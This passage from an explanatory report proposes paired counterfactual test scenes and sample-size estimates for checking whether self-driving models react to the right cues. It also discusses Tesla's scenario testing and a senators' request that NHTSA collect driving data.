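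Codevilla and colleagues found that results can depend heavily on the random seed, so the company should train the smaller models several times. If training compute grows in proportion to the number of clips, one run at each of the two smaller sizes adds about 11% to the compute needed for the full run.

Each test scene would come in pairs, an original and a copy with one thing changed.

| What changes | Correct response | Failure to count |
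|---|---|---|
| How long the car has stood at a light that is now green | Moves off in both | Stays after the longer wait |
| Cars in the next lane pull away while the car's own light is red | Stays in both | Sets off with them |
| The car's recent motion no longer shows it slowing for a stop sign | Stops in both | Drives on |
| A pedestrian in the car's path disappears | Brakes only when the person is there | Makes the same plan in both |
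| A parked van far from the car's path disappears | Makes the same plan in both | Changes its plan |

If the system fails in only one scene of a pair, the altered element probably caused the failure. The company should separately count the pairs where the system fails in both scenes, since those failures more likely come from poor perception or missing examples. It should also report how often the system leaves on red alongside how often it fails to leave on green.

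Distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 2,300 scenes of each type. Tesla reports more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with a pass rate above 99%, so the number of tests is not an obstacle. Those tests are a useful precedent because Tesla sorts the results by road feature, such as roundabouts and crosswalks. But they evaluate one system as a whole, and the summary doesn't separate cars that went too early from cars that waited too long.

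In their letter, the senators ask NHTSA to collect miles driven, road types, traffic violations and unplanned stoppages from every company. With those figures, outsiders could finally calculate how often cars get stuck on real roads, but they would need the paired scenes to learn why. The company could publish one row of failure counts for each model and keep its clips, network and selection rules private.
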